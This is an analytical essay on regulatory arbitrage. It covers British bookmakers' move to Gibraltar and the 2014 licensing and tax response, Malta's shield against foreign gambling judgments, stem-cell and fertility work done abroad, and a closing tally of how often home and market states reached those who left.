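The 2001 reform had made British betting cheap for customers, but a firm in Gibraltar still paid much less tax than one in Britain. On 4 August 2009 William Hill announced that it would move its online sports betting to Gibraltar, and Ladbrokes announced the same move two days later. Ladbrokes had been paying the 15 per cent profits tax, VAT on its costs and a 10 per cent levy on its profits from British racing, while its offshore rivals paid profit taxes of 1 or 2 per cent and no levy, according to Gaming Intelligence. City A.M.'s *Ladbrokes chases William Hill in the exodus to Gibraltar as profits slump* reported that Ladbrokes expected the move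 to save £7 million a year.

Moving an online bookmaker took little effort. Computing's *William Hill shifts online set-up to Gibraltar* reported that William Hill switched its sports betting data centres overnight and planned to increase its staff in Gibraltar from 75 to about 100. It kept its British betting shops because shops have to be near their customers.

British law also let the firms leave without losing their customers. Under the Gambling Act 2005, an online operator needed a British licence only if at least one piece of its gambling equipment was in Great Britain. Operators in Gibraltar, the European Economic Area and four places on a "White List" could advertise to the British without a British licence. One of the four was Antigua, which was then in a dispute with the United States over online gambling.

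In July 2010 William Hill moved its telephone betting offshore too. The NZ Herald commented that the Tote and Betfair were about the only remote betting businesses left in Britain, and that the bargain of 2001 was over. The British Horseracing Authority (2010) complained that racing's income from the levy had fallen from £115 million to £75 million in two years, though it did not attribute the whole fall to firms that had moved. By 2013 betting companies were saving about £250 million a year by being offshore, according to an estimate in the Independent, reproduced in Tax Research UK's *Another day another tax avoidance scandal* (2013).

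Britain would have needed a very large second tax cut to keep the betting firms, because Gibraltar could tax foreign firms at a tiny rate and still gain revenue and jobs. Britain could not match that rate without giving up most of its own betting revenue.

### What the 2014 Act required

The *Gambling (Licensing and Advertising) Act 2014* became law on 14 May 2014. Under it, an operator needs a licence from the Gambling Commission, the British regulator, if people in Great Britain use its service and it "knows or should know" that they are using it or are likely to. The location of its equipment no longer matters. A foreign casino site that does not want a licence has to keep British customers out, according to the Department for Culture, Media and Sport's notes on the Act (2014). The "should know" test makes it harder for an operator to relabel its British customers, as Binance did with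 its American ones.

The Act also ended the White List and the special treatment of Gibraltar. An unlicensed operator now commits an offence if it advertises a gambling service that people in Britain can use. Before the Act, television channels based elsewhere in the European Economic Area could broadcast gambling advertisements to Britain that British channels could not, and the Act closed that gap.

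In the Department for Culture, Media and Sport's *Draft Gambling (Licensing & Advertising) Bill*, the government had justified the change mainly as consumer protection. It also objected that offshore firms did not pay a fair share of the costs of regulation or of treating problem gamblers. A separate law, the Finance Act 2014, extended gambling duty to foreign firms from 1 December 2014, one month after the licensing rules took effect. It taxed an operator's gross profits from British customers at 15 per cent.

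This is a point-of-consumption tax. Like stamp duty on British shares, it leaves a firm with nothing to gain by moving. Suppose an online casino makes £100 million a year in gross profit, half of it from British customers. The table shows how much duty it would owe Britain if its business did not change.

| Period | If based in Britain | If based in Gibraltar |
|---|---|---|
| Before December 2014 | £15 million | Nothing |
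| From December 2014, at 15% | £7.5 million | £7.5 million |
| From April 2019, at 21% | £10.5 million | £10.5 million |
| From April 2026, at 40% | £20 million | £20 million |

Before the change, a firm in Britain paid duty on its profits from customers all over the world. It now pays only on profits from British customers, so the reform cut duty for a British firm with many foreign players and raised it for a Gibraltar firm with the same customers. Offshore firms had no tax reason to return. At 15 per cent, the casino in Gibraltar would have saved no British duty by moving back to London, and it might have paid more in corporation tax and wages.

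### Why the large firms took out licences

A Gibraltar firm with no property or staff in Britain could have ignored the Act at little immediate risk, since British police cannot make arrests in Gibraltar. The large firms faced a greater risk. William Hill and Ladbrokes were British public companies with hundreds of betting shops that needed licences. A conviction for unlicensed online gambling would have endangered a business worth much more than the duty they wanted to save.

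Firms without shops had to keep advertising to attract new players, because they had no premises for people to walk past and most online casinos offered similar games. Newspapers and broadcasters in Britain could not lawfully carry an unlicensed firm's advertisements. Parliament had used the same method against pirate radio, but this time it offered the firms a lawful way to carry on. The firms also had little prospect of replacing their British customers, since Britain was the world's largest legal market for online gambling, according to a 2009 report quoted by the Cato Institute.

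Britain responded to the bookmakers' first move by relaxing its rule in 2001, less than two and a half years after Victor Chandler's announcement. It responded to the second by requiring the firms to hold British licences from 2014, a little over five years after William Hill's announcement. Most of the second delay came before Parliament acted, since the large firms complied as soon as the law took effect.

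### The Gibraltar operators' court cases

The Gibraltar Betting and Gaming Association, which represents operators there, challenged the licensing rules and the tax separately. In both cases it relied on the freedom to provide services across borders within the European Union, which Britain had not yet left.

The High Court heard the licensing case on 23 and 24 September 2014. The new rules were due to start on 1 October, but the government postponed them to 1 November to give the judge time, the law firm Osborne Clarke reported. The association argued that the Act was disproportionate, discriminatory and irrational. It proposed a "passporting" system instead, under which Britain would have relied on regulators such as Gibraltar's to supervise the firms they licensed.

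On 10 October Mr Justice Green rejected the challenge, calling the case "clear cut", according to *Proportionality challenge to new gambling laws rejected* (2014) by Brick Court Chambers, the chambers of one of the government's barristers. He held that the Act served legitimate aims and saw no reason to doubt Parliament's view that it would work. He also found that passporting would not have achieved those aims, according to Counsel's *Gibraltar Betting Gaming Association Ltd v Secretary of State*.

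The tax case took longer. In July 2015 another High Court judge, Mr Justice Charles, decided that the answer was unclear and referred questions to the EU's Court of Justice. He noted that companies in Gibraltar supplied at least 55 per cent of remote gambling services to customers in Britain, and that the tax was plainly meant mainly to make such companies pay (Out-Law News, 2015).

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 13 June 2017 that the freedom to provide services did not apply between Gibraltar and Britain. The court reasoned in *Judgment in Case C-591/15* (2017) that the freedom covers trade between member states, and that Britain was the member state responsible for Gibraltar. Services between the two therefore counted as trade within one member state, although Gibraltar is not part of the United Kingdom. Mr Justice Green had taken the opposite view in 2014, describing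 Gibraltar as a third territory and not the same member state as Britain, according to Blackstone Chambers, whose barristers acted for the association.

The operators lost the tax case because of Gibraltar's tie to Britain, so the EU court did not have to decide whether the tax restricted trade unfairly. A company in Malta, a separate member state, could have put that question to the court, but it would have faced the government's other argument, that the tax treated British and foreign firms alike. Neither ruling stopped Britain from collecting the tax.

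### How many customers use unlicensed sites

The association had also warned that the new rules would drive customers away from licensed firms. Its representative Peter Howitt predicted in the New Statesman's *UK's new e-gaming and betting regulations could create a new black market* (2014) that the unregulated market would grow sharply. SBC News (2025), a trade publication, cited an estimate that the black market made up around 10 per cent of British betting and gaming. If that is roughly right, licensed firms still had about nine-tenths of the activity more than ten years after the change. There is no comparable estimate for 2014, so the figure does not show whether the black market grew.

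The point-of-consumption rule let Britain raise the tax without sending the large firms back to Gibraltar. Governments raised the rate on online casino games from 15 to 21 per cent in April 2019 and to 40 per cent on 1 April 2026. According to the policy paper *Changes to Gambling Duties*, a new 25 per cent rate for online betting starts on 1 April 2027. Bets on British horse racing are exempt from that increase, and bets in shops stay at 15 per cent.

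Moving does not exempt an operator from these rates, but customers can still avoid them by using an operator that does not pay. At 40 per cent, a licensed casino keeps £60 of every £100 of gross profit from British players before its other costs. An unlicensed one keeps the full £100 and can spend part of the difference on better odds or larger bonuses. The government accepts in its impact documents that some people could turn to the illegal market if licensed gambling becomes more expensive, as the accountancy firm MHA notes in *The Gambling Duty Hikes and the Black Market Threat*.

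Two forecasts from November 2025 differ on how much this matters. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the official forecaster, expected the tax increases to raise £1.1 billion a year by 2029–30, according to Sharecast News' *Gambling stocks slump as OBR confirms higher taxes* (2025). H2 Gambling Capital (2025), a consultancy that serves the gambling industry, expected about £800 million.

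H2 calculated that the new rates would bring in £1.6 billion if nobody changed their behaviour. It expected the government to lose half of that, while the OBR's forecast implies a loss of about a third. H2 also predicted that licensed operators' share of the market would fall to 84 per cent, and to 80 per cent for online casino games, as the illegal market doubled.

The OBR's estimate of the fall in demand combines people who gamble less, people who switch to a type of gambling with a lower tax and people who go to unlicensed operators, so it does not show how many customers the OBR expected to move to illegal sites. The Treasury loses as much tax from someone who gives up online slot machines as from someone who plays them on an illegal site, but only the second person loses the protection of the licensing rules. H2's customers benefit from a high estimate of the illegal market, which they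 can use to argue for lower taxes, while the government benefits from a forecast of higher revenue. The OBR's independence from ministers gives its revenue figure more weight, but both organisations made their predictions before the 40 per cent rate took effect.

### Malta's law against foreign gambling judgments

Gibraltar's operators tried to overturn the law of the state where their customers lived. Malta, which licenses many of Europe's online casinos, instead changed its own law to protect its operators from foreign courts. Companies with Maltese licences had accepted players from Austria, where a single company has the right to offer online casino games, and from Germany, which banned such games in most of the country until July 2021. The companies argued that EU law entitled them to do so. Many players later sued for their losses, and Austrian and German courts often held that a contract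 with a casino without a local licence was void and ordered the company to repay the money.

A player with such a judgment usually has to collect it in Malta, where the company has its assets. Courts outside the EU would often refuse to help, as Goldsmith observed. But within the EU, the courts of one member state must generally enforce civil judgments from another without reconsidering the case, unless enforcement would plainly conflict with their own public policy.

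In June 2023 Malta used this exception to add Article 56A to its Gaming Act. The article makes it Maltese public policy that nobody may sue a licensed gaming company over its services if the claim would undermine the lawful supply of gambling from Malta and the activity was legal under Maltese law. Maltese courts must refuse to enforce foreign judgments in such cases. The article also protects the company's directors and other senior staff.

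Suppose a woman in Vienna loses €30,000 at a Maltese online casino and an Austrian court orders the casino to repay her. If she asks a Maltese court to seize the money from the company's bank in Malta, Article 56A requires the court to refuse. But the article does not bind courts elsewhere, so she could still ask a German court to seize money the company holds in Germany. Malta can protect a company's assets only while they are in Malta, which is a serious limit for a business that collects payments across Europe.

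The European Commission opened infringement proceedings against Malta in June 2025 because it considered Article 56A incompatible with the EU's rules on enforcing judgments. Such proceedings can end in the EU's Court of Justice, which can eventually impose fines. In January 2026 that court ruled in *Wunner*, in which an Austrian player had sued the directors of an insolvent Maltese casino company. It held that such claims are normally governed by the law of the country where the player lives, so players living in Austria can rely on Austrian law against the directors personally. The court did not decide whether Article 56A is valid. A player who wins may still have to enforce the judgment in Malta if the directors keep their money there.

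## Stem-cell scientists and fertility patients who went abroad

Scientists and patients have gone abroad for research or treatment that their own countries banned, restricted or refused to pay for, and governments have rarely pursued them. Britain was able to bring offshore bookmakers under its law because their customers stayed in Britain. By contrast, scientists who emigrate usually leave no customers behind, and patients come home after their treatment is over. The home state can punish people for what they did abroad, as Italy now does with surrogacy, or accept that its rule does not apply there.

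### What the United States limited in 2001

Embryonic stem cells can develop into nearly any tissue in the body. Researchers take them from embryos about a week old, which normally destroys the embryo. The cells can keep dividing in a laboratory for years, and all the descendants of one embryo's cells are called a line.

From 1996 the US Congress barred federal money for research that destroys embryos, so the biotechnology company Geron paid for the work that produced the first human embryonic stem-cell lines in 1998. On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on lines that already existed, but not for creating new ones or studying any created later. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001) states that the decision concerned only the use of federal funds.

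A scientist with private money could therefore carry on, except in the few states that restricted embryo research themselves. But the federal government paid for most basic biomedical research at universities, and scientists had to keep privately funded work on new lines separate from federally funded work. A laboratory that had bought a microscope with a federal grant for mouse cells could not use it to study a new human line. The White House had counted more than 60 lines that would qualify for federal money, but five years later only 21 did. The limits lasted until March 2009.

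### Roger Pedersen's move to Cambridge

Roger Pedersen of the University of California, San Francisco, the scientist most often cited as having left because of this policy, had decided to go before Bush announced it. He said in July 2001 that he would move to Cambridge that September. In April he had suspended his work on deriving new stem-cell lines on campus, although it was privately funded, according to Times Higher Education's *US fears brain drain to UK* (2001). The university was unsure whether federal payments towards its overheads meant such work had to be done off campus.

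Vaughan (2012), writing for Stanford's medical school, gives Pedersen's own account. He had applied for a federal grant under the Clinton administration's rules, but early in 2001 officials phoned to say they were ending his application. His only remaining stem-cell money was a university grant tied to Geron's contribution. He compared his situation to that of his father's sawmill, which had closed when its main customer went out of business.

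Britain also recruited Pedersen. During a short sabbatical at Cambridge in 2000, he followed Parliament's debate on embryo research, and the head of the clinical school suggested that he stay. The Medical Research Council gave him an accelerated grant under a scheme that offered leading foreign scientists up to £1 million without a detailed proposal. He broke no American law by leaving, so the United States had nothing to enforce against him.

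### Whether other scientists followed

Aaron Levine, then a doctoral student at Princeton, surveyed stem-cell scientists at American universities and non-profit institutes in September and October 2005. He wrote to 1,033 and received 365 usable replies. For comparison, he then surveyed biomedical researchers in less controversial fields, and 1,029 replied. *Policy Considerations for States Supporting Stem Cell Research* (Levine, 2006) reports that 34 per cent of those who ran stem-cell laboratories thought they were likely to leave their institution within three or four years, compared with 21 per cent in the other fields.

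A second paper from the same surveys covered job offers. Heads of stem-cell laboratories were 1.6 times as likely as their counterparts to have had any offer in the past year, and 5.3 times as likely to have had one from abroad, according to extracts in California Stem Cell Report's *Hard Data* (2006). Levine estimated that 12 per cent of the stem-cell group had received both a foreign and a domestic offer.

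These numbers show that stem-cell scientists had more chances to leave, but not that they left. The field was new and growing fast, so foreign universities would probably have recruited its scientists whatever the American policy. A survey of people working in the United States in 2005 also could not count those who had already left. Among junior researchers, 21 per cent of stem-cell scientists named another country as their preferred destination, against 7 per cent in other fields, but Levine attributed this to the larger number of foreigners in stem-cell research.

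Levine's evidence on moves between American states is stronger. Scientists rated their chance of leaving on a scale of one to ten. After adjusting for age, tenure and other differences, stem-cell scientists in states with restrictive laws gave ratings about one point higher. Working on stem cells had no clear effect by itself.

Addresses on published papers, which record where researchers worked, show at most a brief rise in moves abroad around 2003. The United States also kept its lead. *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States* (Vakili, McGahan and colleagues, 2015) counted 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010. Scientists in the United States contributed to 34 per cent of them, about the same as their share in two related fields that the policy did not affect. Economists who tracked citations to the early breakthroughs estimated a considerable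 loss of American output, so the policy may have reduced American research more than this comparison suggests. Neither result suggests that scientists left in large numbers.

Some of the work moved abroad even though the scientists stayed. Almost 30 per cent of American papers on these cells had a foreign co-author, and the partners were disproportionately in countries with permissive rules. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (Moon and Cho, 2014) found this pattern in the derivation of new cell lines, which the federal policy had targeted most directly. An American scientist could leave the derivation to a laboratory in Israel or Britain and share the results, much as New York banks booked swaps in London without moving their traders.

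Others probably changed what they studied. Levine surveyed 370 researchers when a legal challenge briefly stopped federal funding again in 2010. Fifty said they were delaying work on embryonic stem cells and 34 said they were moving away from it, according to California Healthline's *Survey*.

### California's $3 billion

In November 2004 Californians passed Proposition 71, a measure to spend $3 billion on stem-cell research over ten years. Its supporters had used Pedersen's departure as a warning of what the state could lose. Lawsuits delayed the money, and the first grants, worth $12.1 million, went out only in April 2006.

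Scientists responded before the money arrived. In Levine's survey, 57 per cent of those who used or expected to use human embryonic stem cells named California as the state where they would most like to work. Stem-cell scientists received about 34 per cent of their job offers from California, compared with 11 per cent for scientists in the other fields. PBS NewsHour later reported that Californian laboratories had recruited almost 50 stem-cell researchers, including Shinya Yamanaka from Japan.

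California had other attractions, including a large biotechnology industry, and only 15 per cent of laboratory heads called state funding the most important factor in a move. More chose the strength of the local network of collaborators. But Vakili and colleagues found that the output of states that funded the research in 2005 or 2006 pulled away from that of other states from about 2007, roughly when the grants would have begun to produce papers.

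California could offer this alternative because the federal government had only withheld its own money. If Congress had made the research a crime, no state could have made it legal by paying for it. Carl Gulbrandsen, who ran an institute in Wisconsin that distributed stem cells, complained in *Follow the Money* that California's grants and salaries would make it more expensive for other states to attract and keep scientists.

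### Germany's penalties for work abroad

Germany's Embryo Protection Act of 1991 makes it a crime to create embryonic stem-cell lines. In 2000 the neuroscientist Oliver Brüstle set off a national debate by applying for public money for a project that needed imported cells, as Taupitz describes in *The German Stem Cell Act*. The resulting law of June 2002 allowed scientists with a permit to import and use only foreign lines created before 1 January 2002. The cut-off was meant to ensure that German demand did not lead anyone to destroy more embryos.

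Anyone who imported or used embryonic stem cells without a permit faced up to three years in prison or a fine. The law did not specify whether "use" meant only use in Germany. A presentation to the Deutscher Ethikrat (2009), the national ethics council, listed this as an open question, along with whether the general rules of criminal law could make a researcher in Germany liable for acts abroad.

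Those general rules created two risks. A person who helps from Germany with an act abroad can be guilty even if the act is legal where it takes place. A biologist in Bonn who emailed advice to a team in Haifa about a line created in 2004 might have committed an offence, even though the team had not. German criminal law also covers what public officials do abroad in the course of their duties, and German professors are usually civil servants. The Scientist reported that a legal opinion for the German Research Foundation therefore warned professors to take care even when they worked in other countries. Stafford, a journalist for the magazine, wrote that leaving the country might be the only legal way for scientists in Germany to produce embryonic stem cells.

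Prosecutors could charge people under this law for acts abroad if those people still lived and worked in Germany. A scientist who resigned and took a post in Britain was largely out of its reach. For those who stayed, the fear of prosecution seems to have mattered more than any actual trial.

On 11 April 2008 the Bundestag voted by 346 to 228 to relax the Stem Cell Act. Under the *Gesetz zur Änderung des Stammzellgesetzes* (Bundestag, 2008), the Act now covers only the import of stem cells and the use of cells that are in Germany, and the cut-off date moved to 1 May 2007. According to a rival bill with the same territorial limit (Bundestag, 2008), the limit would mean that German researchers could no longer be punished under the Act for taking part in projects abroad.

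| What a scientist based in Germany does | Before the amendment | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Imports a line created in 2005 | Illegal | Legal with a permit |
| Imports a line created in 2008 | Illegal | Illegal |
| Works in Israel on a line created in 2005 | Possibly a crime | Outside the Stem Cell Act |
| Advises a team in Israel that uses such a line | Possibly a crime | Outside the Stem Cell Act |
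| Creates a new line in Germany | Illegal | Illegal |

Scientists' complaints about old cells and isolation from foreign research led Parliament to relax some of its rules. But it did not change the Embryo Protection Act, so helping foreign colleagues create new lines probably remained legally risky.

Germany produced 4 per cent of papers on human embryonic stem cells but 8 per cent of papers on other stem cells, according to Vakili and colleagues. The ten countries they classed as restrictive together produced 11 per cent of the first group and 28 per cent of the second. Public opinion differed between countries, as did the law, so the gap does not measure the effect of the penalties alone. But it is much larger than anything they found for the American funding limits.

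### John Zhang's embryo, made in New York and implanted in Mexico

Mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply it with energy, carry a small amount of their own DNA. A child inherits this DNA only from its mother, and faults in it can cause fatal disease. In mitochondrial replacement, doctors move the chromosomes from the mother's egg into a donor's egg whose own chromosomes have been removed. The child gets nearly all its genes from its parents but its mitochondria from the donor. The change is heritable, because a daughter would pass the donor's mitochondria on to her own children.

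John Zhang, who runs the New Hope Fertility Center in New York, used the technique for a Jordanian couple. The mother carried a mutation that causes Leigh syndrome, a disease of the nervous system, and had lost two children to it. In New York, Zhang's team collected the eggs, replaced the mitochondria, fertilised the eggs, and tested and froze the embryos. They then sent an embryo to Mexico and placed it in the mother's womb at Zhang's clinic there. A boy was born in April 2016, the first child known to result from this form of the treatment.

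Zhang had moved only the last step to Mexico. BuzzFeed dates his first procedure there to the summer of 2015. He said he went because Mexico had no rules on the technique. In the United States he would have needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a clinical trial.

In December 2015 Congress added a clause to the annual budget law that bars the FDA from reviewing any application for a trial in which researchers deliberately create or modify an embryo to include a heritable genetic change. A trial may not start without the FDA's clearance, so the clause effectively bans such trials, although it does not forbid the treatment itself. Congress has renewed it since. Zhang went to Mexico before the clause existed, so it cannot explain why he left, but it closed the lawful route when he tried to come back.

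On 22 April 2016, after the birth, he asked to meet the FDA about a proposed trial, but the agency refused because of the clause. He promised not to use the technique in the United States again without the FDA's permission, according to Mitochondrial Disease News' *FDA Warns Fertility Doctor Against Marketing Three-Parent Embryo Process*.

The FDA wrote to him again on 4 August 2017, about two years after the procedure in Mexico. The agency noted that he had formed a genetically modified embryo in the United States and, by his own account, exported it, and objected that his companies were still marketing the technique (FDA, 2017). BioNews reported that they were advertising it both as a cure for mitochondrial disease and as a solution to age-related infertility.

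The FDA's letter to Zhang was mild, given that he had a clinic in Manhattan and the United States could easily have taken stronger action against him. It was an "untitled letter", a step below a formal warning letter, and imposed no fine. In it, the FDA told Zhang what he could not advertise or do in the United States, most of which he had already promised not to do. Leigh Turner, a bioethicist, told Gizmodo that Zhang's company could continue with the technique only by moving abroad.

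The letter had no effect on foreign clinics. A clinic in Kyiv had already announced a birth in January 2017 after using a related method for infertility, and a team in Athens announced another in April 2019. The American rule stopped the treatment in the United States, but patients who could afford to travel could still seek it abroad.

### Britain's licensed programme

Britain legalised mitochondrial replacement in 2015. A clinic needs a licence from the fertility regulator, which must also approve each patient, and only women at risk of passing on serious mitochondrial disease are eligible. *FDA Reprimands Fertility Doctor for Marketing Genetic Modification of Human Embryos*, an article by the campaign group Center for Genetics and Society, points out that using the treatment for infertility alone, as Zhang's companies proposed, is illegal in Britain.

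The regulator licensed a clinic in Newcastle in 2017. In July 2025 the Newcastle team reported that seven women had delivered eight babies, all healthy at birth. The team moved much more slowly than Zhang, but it published results for a group of patients and arranged to follow the children's development. The parents of the boy Zhang helped to conceive declined long-term monitoring, so his case added little to what doctors know about safety.

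British women at high risk of passing on mitochondrial disease can now seek mitochondrial donation lawfully at home, so they have much less reason to visit a clinic in a country without rules. American women at the same risk have no lawful way to get it at home. The British programme does not offer it for infertility, so people who want it for that purpose have as much reason to travel as before.

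### Stem-cell treatment in the Cayman Islands

The FDA went further against Regenerative Sciences, a Colorado company that treated joint injuries with patients' own stem cells. Its doctors took bone marrow from a patient, multiplied the stem cells in a laboratory, and injected them into the injured joint. The FDA regarded the cultured cells as a drug that needed its approval. The company replied that it was practising medicine, which the states regulate.

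The government sued in 2010. A federal court ordered the company to stop in 2012, and an appeals court upheld the order in February 2014. The judges held that growing the cells changed them too much for the exemption that covers simple tissue transplants. Federal law applied even though the doctor, patient and cells were all in Colorado, because the mixture injected into patients included an antibiotic from another state.

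By then the company had moved the procedure to Grand Cayman, where it was legal, while its American clinics offered treatments that did not involve growing the cells. An American with a damaged knee could consult a doctor in Colorado and fly to Grand Cayman for the injection.

The FDA won its case, but anyone willing to pay for the trip could still get the treatment. The United States had blocked payments to offshore betting companies, but it did not try to stop patients from paying a clinic in Cayman. Online bettors placed their bets from home in the United States, whereas the patients were in Cayman when the doctor injected the cells, so the sale took place abroad.

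### Italy's law on surrogacy abroad

In 2004 Italy banned surrogacy, in which a woman carries a child for others to raise. Couples then went to countries where it was legal, such as the United States and Canada. In October 2024 the Senate voted 84 to 58 to extend the ban to Italian citizens who use surrogacy abroad. They face three months to two years in prison and a fine of €600,000 to €1 million.

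Italy's 2024 law applies on the basis of nationality. If an Italian man and his American wife hire a surrogate in California, he can be punished in Italy but she cannot. He could not avoid this by choosing another country for the surrogacy. He would have to give up his Italian citizenship before it took place.

If the couple come home, Italy can prosecute without extradition from California. They will probably ask an Italian town hall to register the child, which would alert the authorities to a possible surrogacy. Proving it is harder, because the contract, the clinic's records and the surrogate are all in California, where the surrogacy was legal, and officials there may have little reason to help. Heterosexual couples can conceal surrogacy more easily than two men can, and critics see the law as aimed mainly at gay couples.

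The law may deter people even if there are few trials, because a fine of €600,000 would ruin most families. But it has little effect on Italians who live abroad and do not plan to return. Prosecutors and judges may also be reluctant to apply the law, because a conviction would punish parents whose child already lives with them.

### Companies that want to edit embryos

In 2025 several American start-ups announced plans to edit the DNA of human embryos to prevent inherited disease. The budget clause that blocked Zhang's trial also prevents the FDA from considering trials by these companies, so a company that wanted to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo would have to go abroad.

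Bootstrap Bio, a California startup, sought funds for gene editing (Bloomberg, *‘Superbabies’ Startup Seeks Funds for Controversial Gene Editing Push*, 2025). Information for investors suggested that it might begin human trials in Honduras in 2026 or 2027, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The tech billionaires and rogue scientists moving to commercialize CRISPR babies*. The trials did not begin. The company said it had ceased operations in late 2025 (WIRED, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society). Manhattan Genomics, in New York, also closed, in March 2026 according to a post by its co-founder Cathy Tie cited in Undark (2026).

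A third company, Preventive, is still active. It has looked for places to work abroad, including the United Arab Emirates, according to *Build-A-Baby*, an article in the student publication Viterbi Conversations in Ethics that relies on earlier press reports. Executives had said privately that they had found a couple with a genetic disease who were interested in taking part. A reporter told KQED that the founder, Lucas Harrington, called this inaccurate and said the company would not bring a baby to term until research had shown that the method was safe. *The start-ups dreaming of creating genetically modified babies* (Piquard, 2026) names Origin Genomics as another company still pursuing the idea in May 2026.

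None of these companies is known to have implanted an edited embryo anywhere. WIRED attributed the two closures to lack of money and internal conflict, not to enforcement. Some founders and investors are known to have considered going abroad, but no company is known to have done so.

### Why governments seldom pursued them

In several of these cases, nobody had broken a law that the home state could enforce. Pedersen left a job in America for one in Britain. The Cayman clinic treated people where the treatment was legal. If a government has only refused to fund or approve something, it has no offence to charge people with when they do it abroad.

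The governments had also often achieved much of what they wanted. Bush's stated aim was to keep taxpayers' money from encouraging the destruction of embryos, and British-funded research in Cambridge did not conflict with that aim. Germany's aim was wider. Its parliament did not want German demand to cause the destruction of embryos abroad, and Germany was the country that threatened people over foreign research.

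The defendants would have drawn sympathy. Zhang's patient had lost two children, and Italian prosecutors would have had to take new parents to court. Few voters would have gained from these prosecutions, whereas American betting laws protected licensed casinos and state revenue as well as gamblers. There were also few cases, and the direct medical risks fell mainly on patients who had agreed to them and on their children, most of whom were far from the officials who would have had to investigate.

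None of these governments believed that a stem-cell line in Cambridge or a knee injection in Cayman could endanger people at home. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence of how a state would respond to an activity it considered dangerous wherever it took place.

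## How often states reached those who left

States punished or licensed someone in seven of the nine cases where a departed firm still had customers in the state, and in none of the seven where the state had lost the activity and had no such customers. The cases described so far are few and not a random sample, so these counts are better evidence of what helps a state succeed than of how often states succeed.

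### Seventeen cases and their outcomes

Each row below pairs one firm, person or group with one state, so Binance appears twice. The table leaves out FTX and Terraform, which collapsed before any state stopped them. It also leaves out BitMEX, which kept offices in the United States. The table does not count the United States as a market state because of patients who flew to the Cayman Islands for treatment, since they bought it abroad.

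| What moved | Home state | State that acted | Means used | Enforcement lag | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share trading, from 1984 | Sweden | Sweden (home) | Repeal of the tax | 7 years 11 months | Rule repealed |
| Swaps, from 2013 | United States | United States (home) | Wider rules proposed, then dropped | No change in conduct | Rule relaxed (disputed) |
| Binance, 2017 | China | China (home) | Wider bans | No change in conduct | Not reached |
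| Binance, 2017 | China | United States (market) | Prosecution, fine, monitors | 6 years 2 months | Activity stopped for Americans (disputed) |
| Bitcoin miners, 2021 | China | China (home) | Ban on mining | No change abroad | Not reached (disputed) |
| Radio London, Radio Scotland and Radio 270 | Britain | Britain (both) | Ban on supplies and advertising | At most 3 years 5 months | Activity stopped |
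| Radio Caroline, 1964 | Britain | Britain (both) | The same ban, then a raid with the Dutch | 25 years 5 months | Punished, activity continued (disputed) |
| HavenCo, 2000 | None clear | None | None | None | Not reached |
| World Sports Exchange, 1996 | United States | United States (both) | Prosecution of Jay Cohen | No change in conduct | Punished, activity continued |
| BetonSports, after 1993 | United States | United States (both) | Arrests, court order, phone lines cut | At most 13 years 2 months | Activity stopped for Americans |
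| PartyGaming | None clear | United States (market) | Payments law, later a settlement | Unknown | Activity stopped for Americans |
| PokerStars | None clear | United States (market) | Seizure of web address, orders against bank accounts | Unknown | Activity stopped for Americans |
| Bookmakers, 1999 | Britain | Britain (both) | Tax cut | 2 years 5 months | Rule relaxed |
| Bookmakers, 2009 | Britain | Britain (both) | Licence and tax based on the customer's location | 5 years 3 months | Brought under licence |
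| Roger Pedersen, 2001 | United States | None | None, as he broke no law | None | Not reached |
| John Zhang's embryo transfers, 2015 | United States | United States (home) | FDA letter | About 2 years | Activity stopped (disputed) |
| Regenerative Sciences | United States | United States (home) | Court order | No change abroad | Not reached |

A state can punish a firm and also stop its activity, so a case such as PartyGaming's may appear in both of the last two columns of the next table.

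| Role of the state | Cases | Someone punished or licensed | Activity stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home state only | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| Market state only | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both home and market state | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Neither (HavenCo) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 17 | 7 | 6 |

Home states of either kind therefore punished or licensed someone in 4 of 13 cases and stopped the activity in 3. Market states of either kind punished or licensed someone in 7 of 9 cases and stopped the activity in 5. In most of the six cases in the last column, "stopped" means only that the firm gave up its customers in the state that acted. Only the three British radio stations clearly closed altogether.

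Five of the classifications are open to dispute. Binance had to leave the American market but remained the world's largest exchange, so it could count as punished and still operating. Zhang had already promised most of what the FDA asked of him in its letter, so he might count as not reached. If both changed, the number of cases in which the activity stopped would fall from six to four. China's miners could count as stopped if China only wanted mining off its own territory, and that change alone would raise the number from six to seven. Caroline lost its equipment in the 1989 raid but was back on the air within weeks, so the raid might not count as a real punishment. In that case, the number of cases in which someone was punished or licensed would fall from seven to six. The swaps case could move from "rule relaxed" to "not reached" without affecting either count. If all five classifications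 changed, someone would have been punished or licensed in six cases and the activity would have stopped in five.

### A median lag of almost six years

The lag can be dated in eight cases, at about 24, 29, 41, 63, 74, 95, 158 and 305 months. The median is 68.5 months, or about five years and eight months, halfway between the British bookmakers' 63 months and Binance's 74.

The median depends somewhat on what counts as a change of conduct and which cases are included. If Caroline's lag ended in 1967, when the British ban took effect and it had to find Dutch suppliers, the median falls to four years and four months. Leaving out Zhang raises it to six years and two months. Two illegal broadcasters that are not in the table, REM Island off the Dutch coast and Allan Weiner's ship off Long Island, each lasted less than a year before police or the Coast Guard arrived. Adding them also lowers the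 median to four years and four months.

The median leaves out nine of the seventeen cases. Seven have no lag because no state's action changed the conduct, and the other two cannot be dated. If the seven were counted as longer than any measured lag, the median of the resulting fifteen cases would be 25 years, which is Caroline's lag.

Most of the delay came before the state acted decisively. Once it did, the three British radio stations, the bookmakers of 2009 and BetonSports all complied quickly.

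### Four possible explanations

Some of these outcomes depended on the connecting factor, as when Britain began to license and tax bookmakers by the customer's location. A suitable connecting factor lets a state bring a case, but the firm may ignore the result. The Wire Act covered any bet sent from the United States, but World Sports Exchange kept taking those bets after Cohen's conviction. Caroline also kept broadcasting after Britain's 1967 Act, which treated an advertisement as taking place wherever people heard it.

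The outcomes in the table most closely track whether the firm needed customers in the state that acted. In seven cases the firm or person stopped or took out a licence, and in six of those the state that acted was a market state. The exception is Zhang, who had a clinic in Manhattan to protect. Only three of the other ten cases involved a market state: Caroline, World Sports Exchange and the bookmakers of 1999, who needed British customers but got a tax cut from the British government.

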